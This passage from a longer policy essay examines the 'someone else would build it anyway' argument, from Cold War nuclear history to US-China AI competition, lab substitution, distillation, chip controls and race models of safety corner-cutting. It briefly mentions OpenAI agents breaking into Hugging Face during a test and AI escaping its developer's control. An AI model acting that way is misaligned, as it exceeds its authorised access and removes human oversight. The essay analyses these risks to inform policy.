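The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, using a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. American intelligence agencies then forecast that the Soviets might have hundreds of such missiles within a few years. Khrushchev encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that a "missile gap" was opening.

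The United States was ahead in long-range missiles. In September 1961, US intelligence agencies used photographs from the first spy satellites to cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers that could reach the United States, which was probably still too high. Kennedy's defence secretary had told reporters in February that there was no gap, but the administration still expanded the missile programme, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

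The compulsion version fails here because the Soviets were not doing what the argument assumes. Unlike in 1944, people on both sides stood to gain from the mistake. Khrushchev wanted to look stronger than he was, the US Air Force wanted more missiles, and Kennedy wanted votes. The Soviets' bluff left them facing a larger American force, and a government that hides its weakness can't easily complain when its rival overestimates it. Many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up the difference, so a race that the US had mostly imagined may have helped cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

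### Limits, failed and partial

In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the plan to the United Nations. It was based on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which Oppenheimer helped to write, but had tougher enforcement. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of the industry, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had warned that the transition would take a considerable time. During that time the Americans would keep their bombs while the Soviets opened their country to inspectors. The Soviets wanted a ban on the weapons first and controls afterwards, and the plan failed.

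This is a difficult form of the assurance problem, because whoever moved first would be exposed while the other prepared to follow. After it failed, Baruch's plan also hindered a simpler one that might have worked without inspectors. Oppenheimer warned Kennan in 1949 that any proposal less strict than Baruch's would cause too much argument inside the government to be ready in time. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, relying on the kind of outside detection that Fermi and Rabi had described, but by then both superpowers had hydrogen bombs.

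The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, set a more modest goal. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Other countries that joined promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. For a country such as Sweden or Japan, the treaty weakened the argument that a neighbour would build the bomb anyway, because inspectors now checked the neighbour.

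The treaty left companies free to compete for nuclear exports, and some of those exports could help a customer build a bomb. Plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel can supply power stations or weapons programs. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The next year West Germany agreed to sell reactors and both kinds of plant to Brazil, which had not joined the treaty. The United States had refused to sell Brazil those plants, so the sale went to a rival, as with the Saudi fighters.

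In response, the exporters, including the Soviet Union, France and West Germany, began meeting in London in 1975 and published common guidelines in 1978. Members would require inspections of what they sold and "exercise restraint" in selling the most sensitive plants. West Germany kept its contract with Brazil but said it would sell no more plants for extracting plutonium. Under heavy American pressure, France abandoned sales of such plants to South Korea and Pakistan. In the same years, President Carter tried and failed to restrain the ordinary arms trade. That trade had more sellers, and they mostly wanted their customers to have the weapons, whereas every nuclear exporter, including Moscow, preferred that its customers not have the bomb.

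The guidelines did not stop every country. Pakistan turned to enriching uranium instead, using designs that one of its engineers had taken from the Netherlands and parts bought from European firms. The switch delayed its bomb but did not prevent it.

In March 1963 Kennedy told a press conference that he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Kennedy had said the weapons would spread "unless we are successful", so the lower number does not prove that he misjudged the danger. American alliances probably did as much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep countries like West Germany from building their own. But dozens of governments could have told themselves that a rival would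 get the bomb anyway, and most of them turned out not to need it. The argument was strongest where a government could name a particular enemy that already had the weapon. India's programme followed China's first test, and Pakistan's followed India's.

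## AI: who would replace a lab that stopped, and how soon

A frontier lab can easily name the rivals who would carry on without it, which most of the governments Kennedy worried about could not do. It also knows roughly how far behind they are, because several organisations publish test scores for every important model. Truman had no comparable information when he decided on the hydrogen bomb. How readily a lab would be replaced, though, depends on who stops. Other American labs would take the place of one that stopped, but if they all slowed down together, the replacement would have to come from China, where the labs are further behind and have far fewer chips.

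### One American lab stops

Five American companies were at or near the frontier in 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times. The median leader in that period stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the longest-lasting, OpenAI's o1, for just over three months.

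In some of those changes, a lab probably overtook its own model, so seven weeks may understate how long a rival needs. But rivals often overtake each other. In Epoch AI's scores for 2025, the lead passed from OpenAI to xAI in July, back to OpenAI in August and on to Google in November. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, it scored 161 against 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, as ProPakistani reported. Epoch AI found that a gap of 8 points in 2026 corresponded to about four months. At that rate, one point is about two weeks of progress, which is what the world would have lost on that measure if Anthropic had never built Claude Fable 5.

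Only the leading lab can directly delay the frontier by stopping. If the third-place lab stops, the others have one less competitor, but a more capable model is already on sale. In the example of the directors whose safety staff wanted a year, the rivals were four months behind. Real rivals are usually closer than that, and they kept releasing models while OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026.

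The delay could be longer if the lab that stopped was about to invent something. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples of how quickly rivals copy an invention. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several labs followed within months, some using several times less compute (processing power). A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. In both cases the rivals knew the invention was possible, as the Soviet physicists did after the Mike test. They might have taken longer without a first success to copy, but nobody knows how much longer.

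Whether competitors can take on all of the lab's customers depends on what happens to its chips. If the lab gives up its rented data centres, competitors can rent them, hire its researchers and replace it almost completely. If it keeps the chips and uses them for safety research, competitors have to serve the extra customers with the chips they already have, and some customers will wait or go without.

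Even so, a lab that stops alone delays a dangerous model only briefly. If the harm from the model fell evenly over ten years and ended on a fixed date, a seven-week delay would avert a little over 1% of it. The delay would matter much more only if the lab learned something important in those seven weeks.

### How far behind the followers are

Most of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The leading American labs mostly keep their best models closed and sell access to them. So the lag of Chinese models is nearly the same as the lag of open-weight models.

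Epoch AI calculated how far Chinese models lagged behind American ones on each day since 2023. It took the best Chinese score on that day and counted back to the last time the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model beat until May 2024, 14 months after its release. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute used a simpler method, measuring how long ago American companies had released closed models that perform about as well as the best Chinese open-weight ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from November 2026, adds an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and a later one by Epoch AI.

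| Who estimated it | Period | Followers | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| AI Security Institute | Most of 2025 | Chinese open-weight models | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| AI Security Institute | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
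| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight models | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3, against Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag is probably longer than most of these figures. They are based on release dates, and American labs often use their best models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. Models trained on another model's answers can also do better on well-known tests than in ordinary use.

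As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, all these estimates also look backwards. They measure how long ago American labs had what Chinese labs have now. Anyone who says that China would build it anyway needs a forecast of how long Chinese labs would take to reach today's American level. If the question is whether America can safely slow down, the forecast has to assume that it does. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues for asking that question.

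### If all the American labs slowed down

Many people in Washington think America can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in September 2026 that Chinese projects "will pull ahead" if democracies slow by more than their lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Both men assume that Chinese labs would keep their present speed with nobody ahead of them.

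In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argued that they would not. The author starts from the lag of about seven months and would add two for models that American labs have not released. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

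The subtraction fits the observed lag, which gives it some support, but people who already know the lag can easily arrive at a number that fits. IFP had little evidence to calibrate the 6.5 months. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington reached a similar result and thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

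Distillation can save so much because American firms now spend more than half of their compute, up from a twentieth in early 2024, on methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A follower can skip much of that computation by training on the finished model's answers. One small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it learned from 800,000 examples written by the company's strongest model. Toner (2026), who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, told a Senate committee about an Anthropic report that Chinese companies had used about 24,000 accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

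ChinaTalk uses the broader term "drafting", from cyclists who ride close behind another rider to meet less wind. Drafting includes distillation, but followers also copy methods that the leaders have already shown to work, hear about promising ideas from researchers who talk or change jobs, and buy training data and practice tasks for much less money a few months after the leaders did. Some also steal secrets. ChinaTalk therefore suggests that drafting is probably worth somewhat more than IFP's 6.5 months.

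Followers would lose most of the help they get from the leader's work if it slowed down. If American labs held every new model back for an extra six months of safety testing, Chinese labs would have nothing new to distil for about six months, so the gap between the best models on each side might hardly change. The followers would also have fewer proven methods to copy and less idea of what to try next. According to a source in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if ChatGPT hadn't existed. The founder of ByteDance has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, reasoning that distillation can keep closing the gap but that it would be "difficult to truly surpass" the leader that way.

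Slowing development hurts the leader more than delaying a release does, and the effect can be roughly estimated. Suppose Chinese labs working alone would progress as fast as the frontier has, but 13 months behind it. If American labs run at a fraction v of their normal speed, the gap closes by 1 − v months every month, so the Chinese labs catch up after 13 ÷ (1 − v) months. An estimate that ignored drafting, the help Chinese labs get from following the leaders, would use 7 instead of 13.

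| Speed of American labs | Months until China catches up, ignoring drafting | Months until China catches up, without drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 7 | 13 |
| Half speed | 14 | 26 |
| Three-quarters speed | 28 | 52 |

If American labs stopped completely, Chinese labs could probably match the last American model within about seven months by copying it. To surpass it, they would need to rely on their own compute, which on these figures would not be enough until about 13 months after the stop. They might surpass it sooner, because a lab that has caught up can use its new model to help build the next one.

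Cutting compute would shorten the American lead less than it might seem. A sixteenfold compute advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling contributes equally to the expected 13-month lead, American labs that gave up half of their compute would lose about 3.25 months. They would have to give up three-quarters before their lead shrank to the 6.5 months that distillation recovers. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it.

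### Nine to one, or sixteen to one

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, and that its lead in months is the wrong thing to protect. He assumes that pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI research so that safety work can keep up, is a good idea, and asks whether America can do it without losing its advantage.

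As AI models do more of the research, compute supplies the research labour as well as running the experiments. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Research can't be divided perfectly among more machines, so he estimates that the American lab would work about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. If it had used up its lead on safety work, it could match its rival's research with about 29% of its own compute. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, America could run about nine times as many, including some for defence. Parrack also thinks a steadier pace might not slow a lab down at all, because accidents and cancelled releases have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months.

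His figures cast doubt on the 13-month figure. If each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, an advantage of nine to one should give a lead of about ten months, and 3.5 to one about six. If the lead from compute were six months, there would be nothing left for drafting to explain, and Chinese labs would lose little if the Americans slowed. IFP compares the top American labs with Chinese labs, while Parrack compares whole countries and then single labs, and it isn't clear which ratio best predicts who leads. Chinese companies would hardly have collected 180 million messages if copying were worthless, so drafting must be worth more than zero months, but 6.5 could easily be too high.

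Parrack considers three ways his argument might fail. China might pool its compute when America couldn't, export controls might fail, or America might lose its lead by accident.

Pooling is a serious objection, because the compute in both countries is split among many companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* (2025) estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. If a Chinese lab with less than about 29% of the country's compute were given all of it, the lab would have more than 3.5 times as much and would overtake a single American lab. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals are misleading because China already has enough chips to match the largest American training runs if it concentrates them. But the American labs could also pool their compute, and CSIS expects a single frontier model to need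 millions of chips by 2030 if present trends continue, which would be much harder for China to assemble.

America could lose its lead by accident because nobody agrees on how large the lead is or should be. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, none had a clear answer. A government that planned a slowdown around a seven-month lead could find out too late that the lead was only four months.

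### Evidence that China is closer than that

China is much closer by some measures. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index for a 2.7% performance gap between the top American and Chinese models. In July 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Strong open-weight releases helped to close it. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks autonomously. After China's Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, a speaker on ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* said that everyone in American AI was now "a little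 bit afraid".

A small percentage gap in scores can take a long time to close. In December 2025 the best American model scored 154.0 on Epoch AI's index and the best Chinese model scored 145.3. The gap was less than 6%, yet no Chinese model had beaten o3, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The gap also varies. By November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on another index, run by Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that difference comes from a change in the index's method.

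Another objection is that outsiders exaggerate China's dependence on American models. Interconnected, a blog whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs, criticizes people in Washington for speaking as if every Chinese lab distils American models, when Anthropic's February report accused only three of them. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the field's main conference. If Chinese labs rely mostly on their own work, an American slowdown would not slow them much, and the seven-month lag would be the right figure to plan with.

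American labs have unintentionally begun to test how much distillation matters. They now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect mass copying, and Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its measures had cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If distillation matters as much as IFP thinks, the Chinese lag should grow over the next year or so, and Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that it could reach nine months. A lag that stayed at four to seven months would suggest that distillation matters less, unless the copiers had found a way around the measures. That is quite possible, because Claude's actions remain visible when a programmer uses it to write software, even with the reasoning hidden, and resellers in China offer access through foreign proxies. Chip rules also became stricter at the same time, so it will be hard to tell how much of any increase in the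 lag is due to the limits on distillation.

### Chips and the suppliers who control them

AI would be easier to restrain than most weapons because frontier labs need enormous numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. The American company Nvidia designs many of the chips that labs want most, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Buyers of armoured vehicles or tear gas, by contrast, have many sellers. A Chinese lab that is refused Nvidia's chips can smuggle them, rent them abroad or buy Chinese ones, but all three options have drawbacks.

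The United States already restricts Chinese companies' access to computing power, and late in 2026 its Commerce Department tightened the rules on Asian data centres that rent it to them. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases since then because it cannot get enough advanced chips, and data centres in the region have spare capacity. Anthropic, which has an interest because it competes with Chinese labs, argues that America mainly needs to avoid squandering its advantage in computing power.

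The Chinese company Huawei is the most likely replacement, as Britain was in the 1985 fighter deal. Chinese suppliers' share of their home market for AI chips rose from under 10% before the American controls of 2022 to nearly 50% three years later, according to Harvard Kennedy School. The share rose partly because fewer American chips reached China, so it does not show that China makes enough of its own. DeepSeek has optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips. Epoch AI found that Huawei's hardware was catching up, but its system for linking chips together carried less than half as much data as Nvidia's. In another analysis, Epoch AI judged that the overall hardware gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and was uncertain after that.

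Governments control chip exports, and a lab that stops on its own cannot use export controls against its rivals. The controls also do nothing about models that are already public, since anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it. Chip companies want to sell more chips, so they have less reason for restraint than the nuclear exporters had.

### How much, and how soon

If a single American lab stopped, the substitution rate would probably be between 0.9 and 1, and the delay would probably be between two weeks and four months. The delay might be longer if the lab had made a real discovery. These are the firmer figures, because rivals have overtaken one another many times since 2024, though no leading lab has left the race for good.

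If all the American labs held back together, the replacement rate would depend on the harm. For dangers that need only one capable system to exist, such as a model that escapes its developer's control, Chinese labs would probably replace most of what the Americans withheld within a few years. A rate between 0.6 and 1 seems reasonable, and the lower end is possible if chip controls hold or Beijing also grows cautious. The delay would be about 7 to 15 months after a full stop, and one to two years or more after a cut to half speed. For harms that grow with use, such as fraud, the rate would be much lower at first. Chinese companies have a ninth of America's compute, so they could do at most about a ninth of the work American models do, unless they got more out of each chip. They also have less money to expand, since the six largest together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

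The Chinese figures could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The 13-month figure comes from past trends in compute, and the estimated value of drafting is based on a few experiments. No leading country has slowed down while others watched. A Chinese national project could also shorten the delay in a way that could not have been predicted from benchmarks.

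## AI: how racing itself can raise the chance of catastrophe

The danger from an AI model depends partly on how carefully its developer trained and tested it, and a company that expects a rival to release first has a reason to test less. Estimates of how soon a rival would replace a lab don't include this added risk from hurrying. CFC makers could add little risk by hurrying, since a kilogram of the gas does the same damage whoever makes it.

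### Skill, safety and enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a small mathematical model, written for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

1. Chance gives each team a skill level c, between 0 and a maximum called μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution).
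3. Precautions cost speed, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
4. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e. Here e is enmity, which runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's win is as bad as a disaster).

The maximum μ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions always beats one that takes all of them. If μ is 2, a very skilled team can take every precaution and still beat a weak one that takes none.

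The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. It is easiest to find when every team knows every other team's skill. Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ and chooses safety s. To win, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and a win at that level is worth s − Δ to it. Staying second is worth (1 − e) × s. So the runner-up cuts corners whenever s is greater than Δ/e, and the leader can keep its lead only by choosing:

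s = Δ/e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e)

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader takes 30% of the possible precautions and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader takes 60% and the risk falls to 40%.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less. If n teams compete and each knows only its own skill, a team chooses s = c / (1 + (n − 1)e). If the teams do not even know their own skill, they all choose s = μ / (ne). In both cases s cannot go above 1. These formulas give the following average risks of disaster when μ is 2:

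| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

*Racing to the Precipice* reports that the danger grows with the number of teams and their enmity, and that both effects are worst where risk-taking matters more than skill. It also reports, as a surprise, that the danger can grow when teams know more about their own and each other's skill. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains little from cutting corners, because skill will probably decide the race anyway, but a team that sees a rival close behind knows that cutting a few corners could decide it. Knowing a rival's skill does not always raise the risk, however. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ (the importance of skill relative to risk-taking)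 of 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own skill and 67% if each knows both.

Frontier labs can see each other's test scores, so they are closest to the last column. In that column, the effect of a withdrawal depends on the number of teams and the withdrawing team's rank. If either of two teams withdraws, the other has no competitor and takes every precaution, so the risk falls from 42% to zero. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the leader's withdrawal leaves the average risk at 67%, because the old runner-up takes the lead and faces, on average, equally close competition from the team behind it. Withdrawal by the third, fourth or fifth team also leaves the risk unchanged. But if the runner-up withdraws, the leader can take more precautions and the risk falls to about 38%.

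So in the model, only the leader can truthfully say that quitting would not make anyone safer. The runner-up can instead say that quitting would not delay a new frontier AI system, since only the leader's withdrawal would do that.

### What the model leaves out

These percentages depend on some drastic simplifications and on the values of μ and e, which nobody can measure, so they are not forecasts.

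In the model, only the winner's safety precautions matter. Real labs run dangerous systems at the same time, and some of the danger arises before anyone has won, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. If each lab's system can cause a catastrophe by itself, the total risk rises with the number of labs even if none of them hurries, and the model's estimate of the danger is too low.

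Other omissions instead make the model overstate the risk of catastrophe. It treats safety only as a drawback, whereas customers will pay for a product that does what they ask, and safety research that one lab publishes can make its rivals' systems safer too. In the model, the teams can't talk to each other, and no government can fine them. Each team also makes only one decision, so no team can respond to a rival's recklessness or reward its restraint.

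The most doubtful assumption may be that the race has a finish line. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* suggests that AI companies may be in a perpetual race, trying to stay ahead without anyone finally winning. It also cites research finding that late entrants in other industries often do better than pioneers, because they can copy the pioneers' research and learn from their mistakes. If being first is worth little, companies have less reason to give up safety for speed. The lead on Epoch AI's index has changed hands every few weeks without ruining the companies that lost it. This is some evidence for this view, though it can't show what would happen if one lab built something far more capable.

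### An experiment with paired strangers

The teams in the model calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) tested how people behave. The two researchers recruited participants online, paired them with strangers and told them they represented companies competing for "technological supremacy".

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

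A winner could also lose everything. The chance of that was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the data of 338 participants from 172 pairs.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Share of choices that were Unsafe | Expected earnings, both always Safe | Expected earnings, both always Unsafe |
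|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

In the first group, players could expect to earn slightly more if both were reckless than if both were safe. In the other two groups, they could expect to earn less than half as much, yet participants still chose Unsafe more often than not. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, the 90% group was not more careful than the 60% group, and people who took more risk in a separate gambling task did not take more in the race.

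After these predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. In most of the analyses, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had just chosen it. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered beforehand, the effect was weaker and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, was 0.048 in one version of the analysis, just under the conventional limit of 0.05, and 0.113 in another version that did not account for players' first moves. When both had just chosen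 Unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

The experiment also could not show that competition causes recklessness, because no participant developed the technology without a rival. A reckless winner harmed only himself, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm people who had no part in the race. The players could not talk to each other, and only a few pounds were at stake. Company directors, who have lawyers, regulators and reputations to consider, might behave differently.

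The players' copying is the most useful result for judging the excuse, because it is some evidence that fear of competition can create it. If labs respond to each other as these players did, a lab that skips a month of testing makes its rivals more likely to skip theirs.

### Why drug companies test their products

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield described the same pressure among companies as a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written while all three were at OpenAI. If one company moves up in the race by spending less on safety, the others expect to fall behind, so they spend less too. They end up in roughly the same positions as before but with more dangerous products, which is worse for all of them.

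They think the cuts could continue until winning is barely worth it. A company might even release a system it believed was worse than no system at all, because a rival's system would be worse. In their example, "worse" means worse for the company. The lesser-evil version of the excuse requires the rival's system to be worse for everybody else, and a company under pressure can easily confuse the two.

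Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, but they do not generally skip safety trials. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* argues that the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers make a dangerous drug expensive for its maker. These forces are weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a catastrophe could cause far more damage than any company could pay for. The paper predates most of today's AI laws, but its reasoning still matters for the excuse that a competitor will do it anyway, because it traces the pressure on labs mainly to weak rules, which labs and governments can change. They could do much less about pressure that came from the technology.

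In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and may then revise their own. One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to build AI and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. On average, the experts gave this risk a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations carried on as they were, with a margin of error from 12% to about 22%. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

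One expert compared AI with the car and chemical industries, where firms have sold products they knew to be harmful, and suspected that competitive pressure "will apply more strongly here given the winner-take-all dynamics". Another thought that developers could easily make the race less intense, since none of them wants an accident that turns the public against the whole industry. They could, for instance, jointly own an insurance company and check each other's safety. This expert was less sure about races between countries.

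The survey as a whole partly supports the second expert. If governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from competition at 7%. That is a drop of about ten points, one of the largest for any risk. Saeri and colleagues caution that the drop may be large only because the risk started high.

I would not lean heavily on the exact figures.

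Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 68 of the 272 said they knew about competition. People who study a danger for a living tend to rate it higher than professional forecasters do. The 24 risks also overlap, since an expert might count a disaster caused by competition under cyberattacks or misaligned AI instead.

### Joining or abstaining

The lesser-evil version of the excuse must also account for the danger that joining the race adds. Suppose a careful lab thinks its own AI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, its rival's AI would carry a 20% risk, and each lab is equally likely to win the race.

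Risk if the lab joins = ½ × 10% + ½ × 20% = 15%

Risk if the lab abstains = 20%

If the lab joins, the risk falls by 5 points. This is the strongest form of the argument, and a lab that believes these numbers has a good reason to compete.

But if its entry makes both companies hurry, adding 5 points to the risk from each, joining gives ½ × 15% + ½ × 25% = 20%, the same as abstaining. Joining can also be worse than abstaining even if nobody hurries. If the rival, left alone, would build the system only 70% of the time, because it might run out of money or be stopped by a new law, abstaining gives 0.7 × 20% = 14%, compared with 15% for joining.

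| Chance that the rival builds it if the lab abstains | Risk if the lab abstains | Risk if it joins and nobody hurries | Added risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| 90% | 18% | 15% | 3 points |
| 75% | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| 70% | 14% | 15% | Joining is already worse |

The gain also depends on how often the careful lab wins. If it wins one race in five, joining cuts the risk from 20% to 18%, so 2 percentage points of added risk would cancel the gain.

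For a single American lab, the chance that somebody else would build a similar system is close to 100%, so whether joining the race makes catastrophe more likely depends on how much risk racing adds and how careful the two companies are. Nobody has measured the added risk, and each lab judges the levels of care for itself, with good reason to overestimate its own. Suppose two equally careful labs each have a true risk of 15%, but each believes that its own risk is 10% and the other's is 20%. Racing adds 4 points. Each lab calculates that the risk is 19% if it joins (the average of 10% and 20%, plus 4 points) and 20% if it abstains. Both join, each thinking that it has made the world slightly safer, but the true risk rises from 15% with one lab to 19% with two.

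### What the winner gets

So far the only thing at stake has been the risk of disaster, but governments and labs also care who wins.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would give the first country to have it a decisive military advantage, and that the United States needed a comfortable lead over China partly so that it could slow down for safety at the critical moment. American officials have made cruder versions of the case. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first, and in September 2026 President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who argue against racing, quote both in *Superintelligence and the Triple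 Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

The race model partly supports Aschenbrenner, because a leader with a larger lead chooses more safety. But each team's skill is fixed in the model, so no team can provoke a rival into speeding up. A country that rushes to widen its lead might provoke its rival in this way, as the American hydrogen bomb test may have hastened the Soviet one. Officials who describe a Chinese victory as a calamity also raise e, the model's measure of enmity between teams, and when e is higher, the same lead produces less safety.

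Sceptics doubt that the prize is so large. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countries could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts expect spies to erode any lead. If either is right, then, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI*, losing would be bearable, so a country could less easily claim that it had no choice but to race.

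Even a mistaken belief in a decisive advantage could be dangerous. A government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might strike while it still has one. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they were stronger and go to war. Rendall and colleagues list war as the second danger of a race, after the other side winning. The third is that people lose control of the AI, in which case neither country wins.

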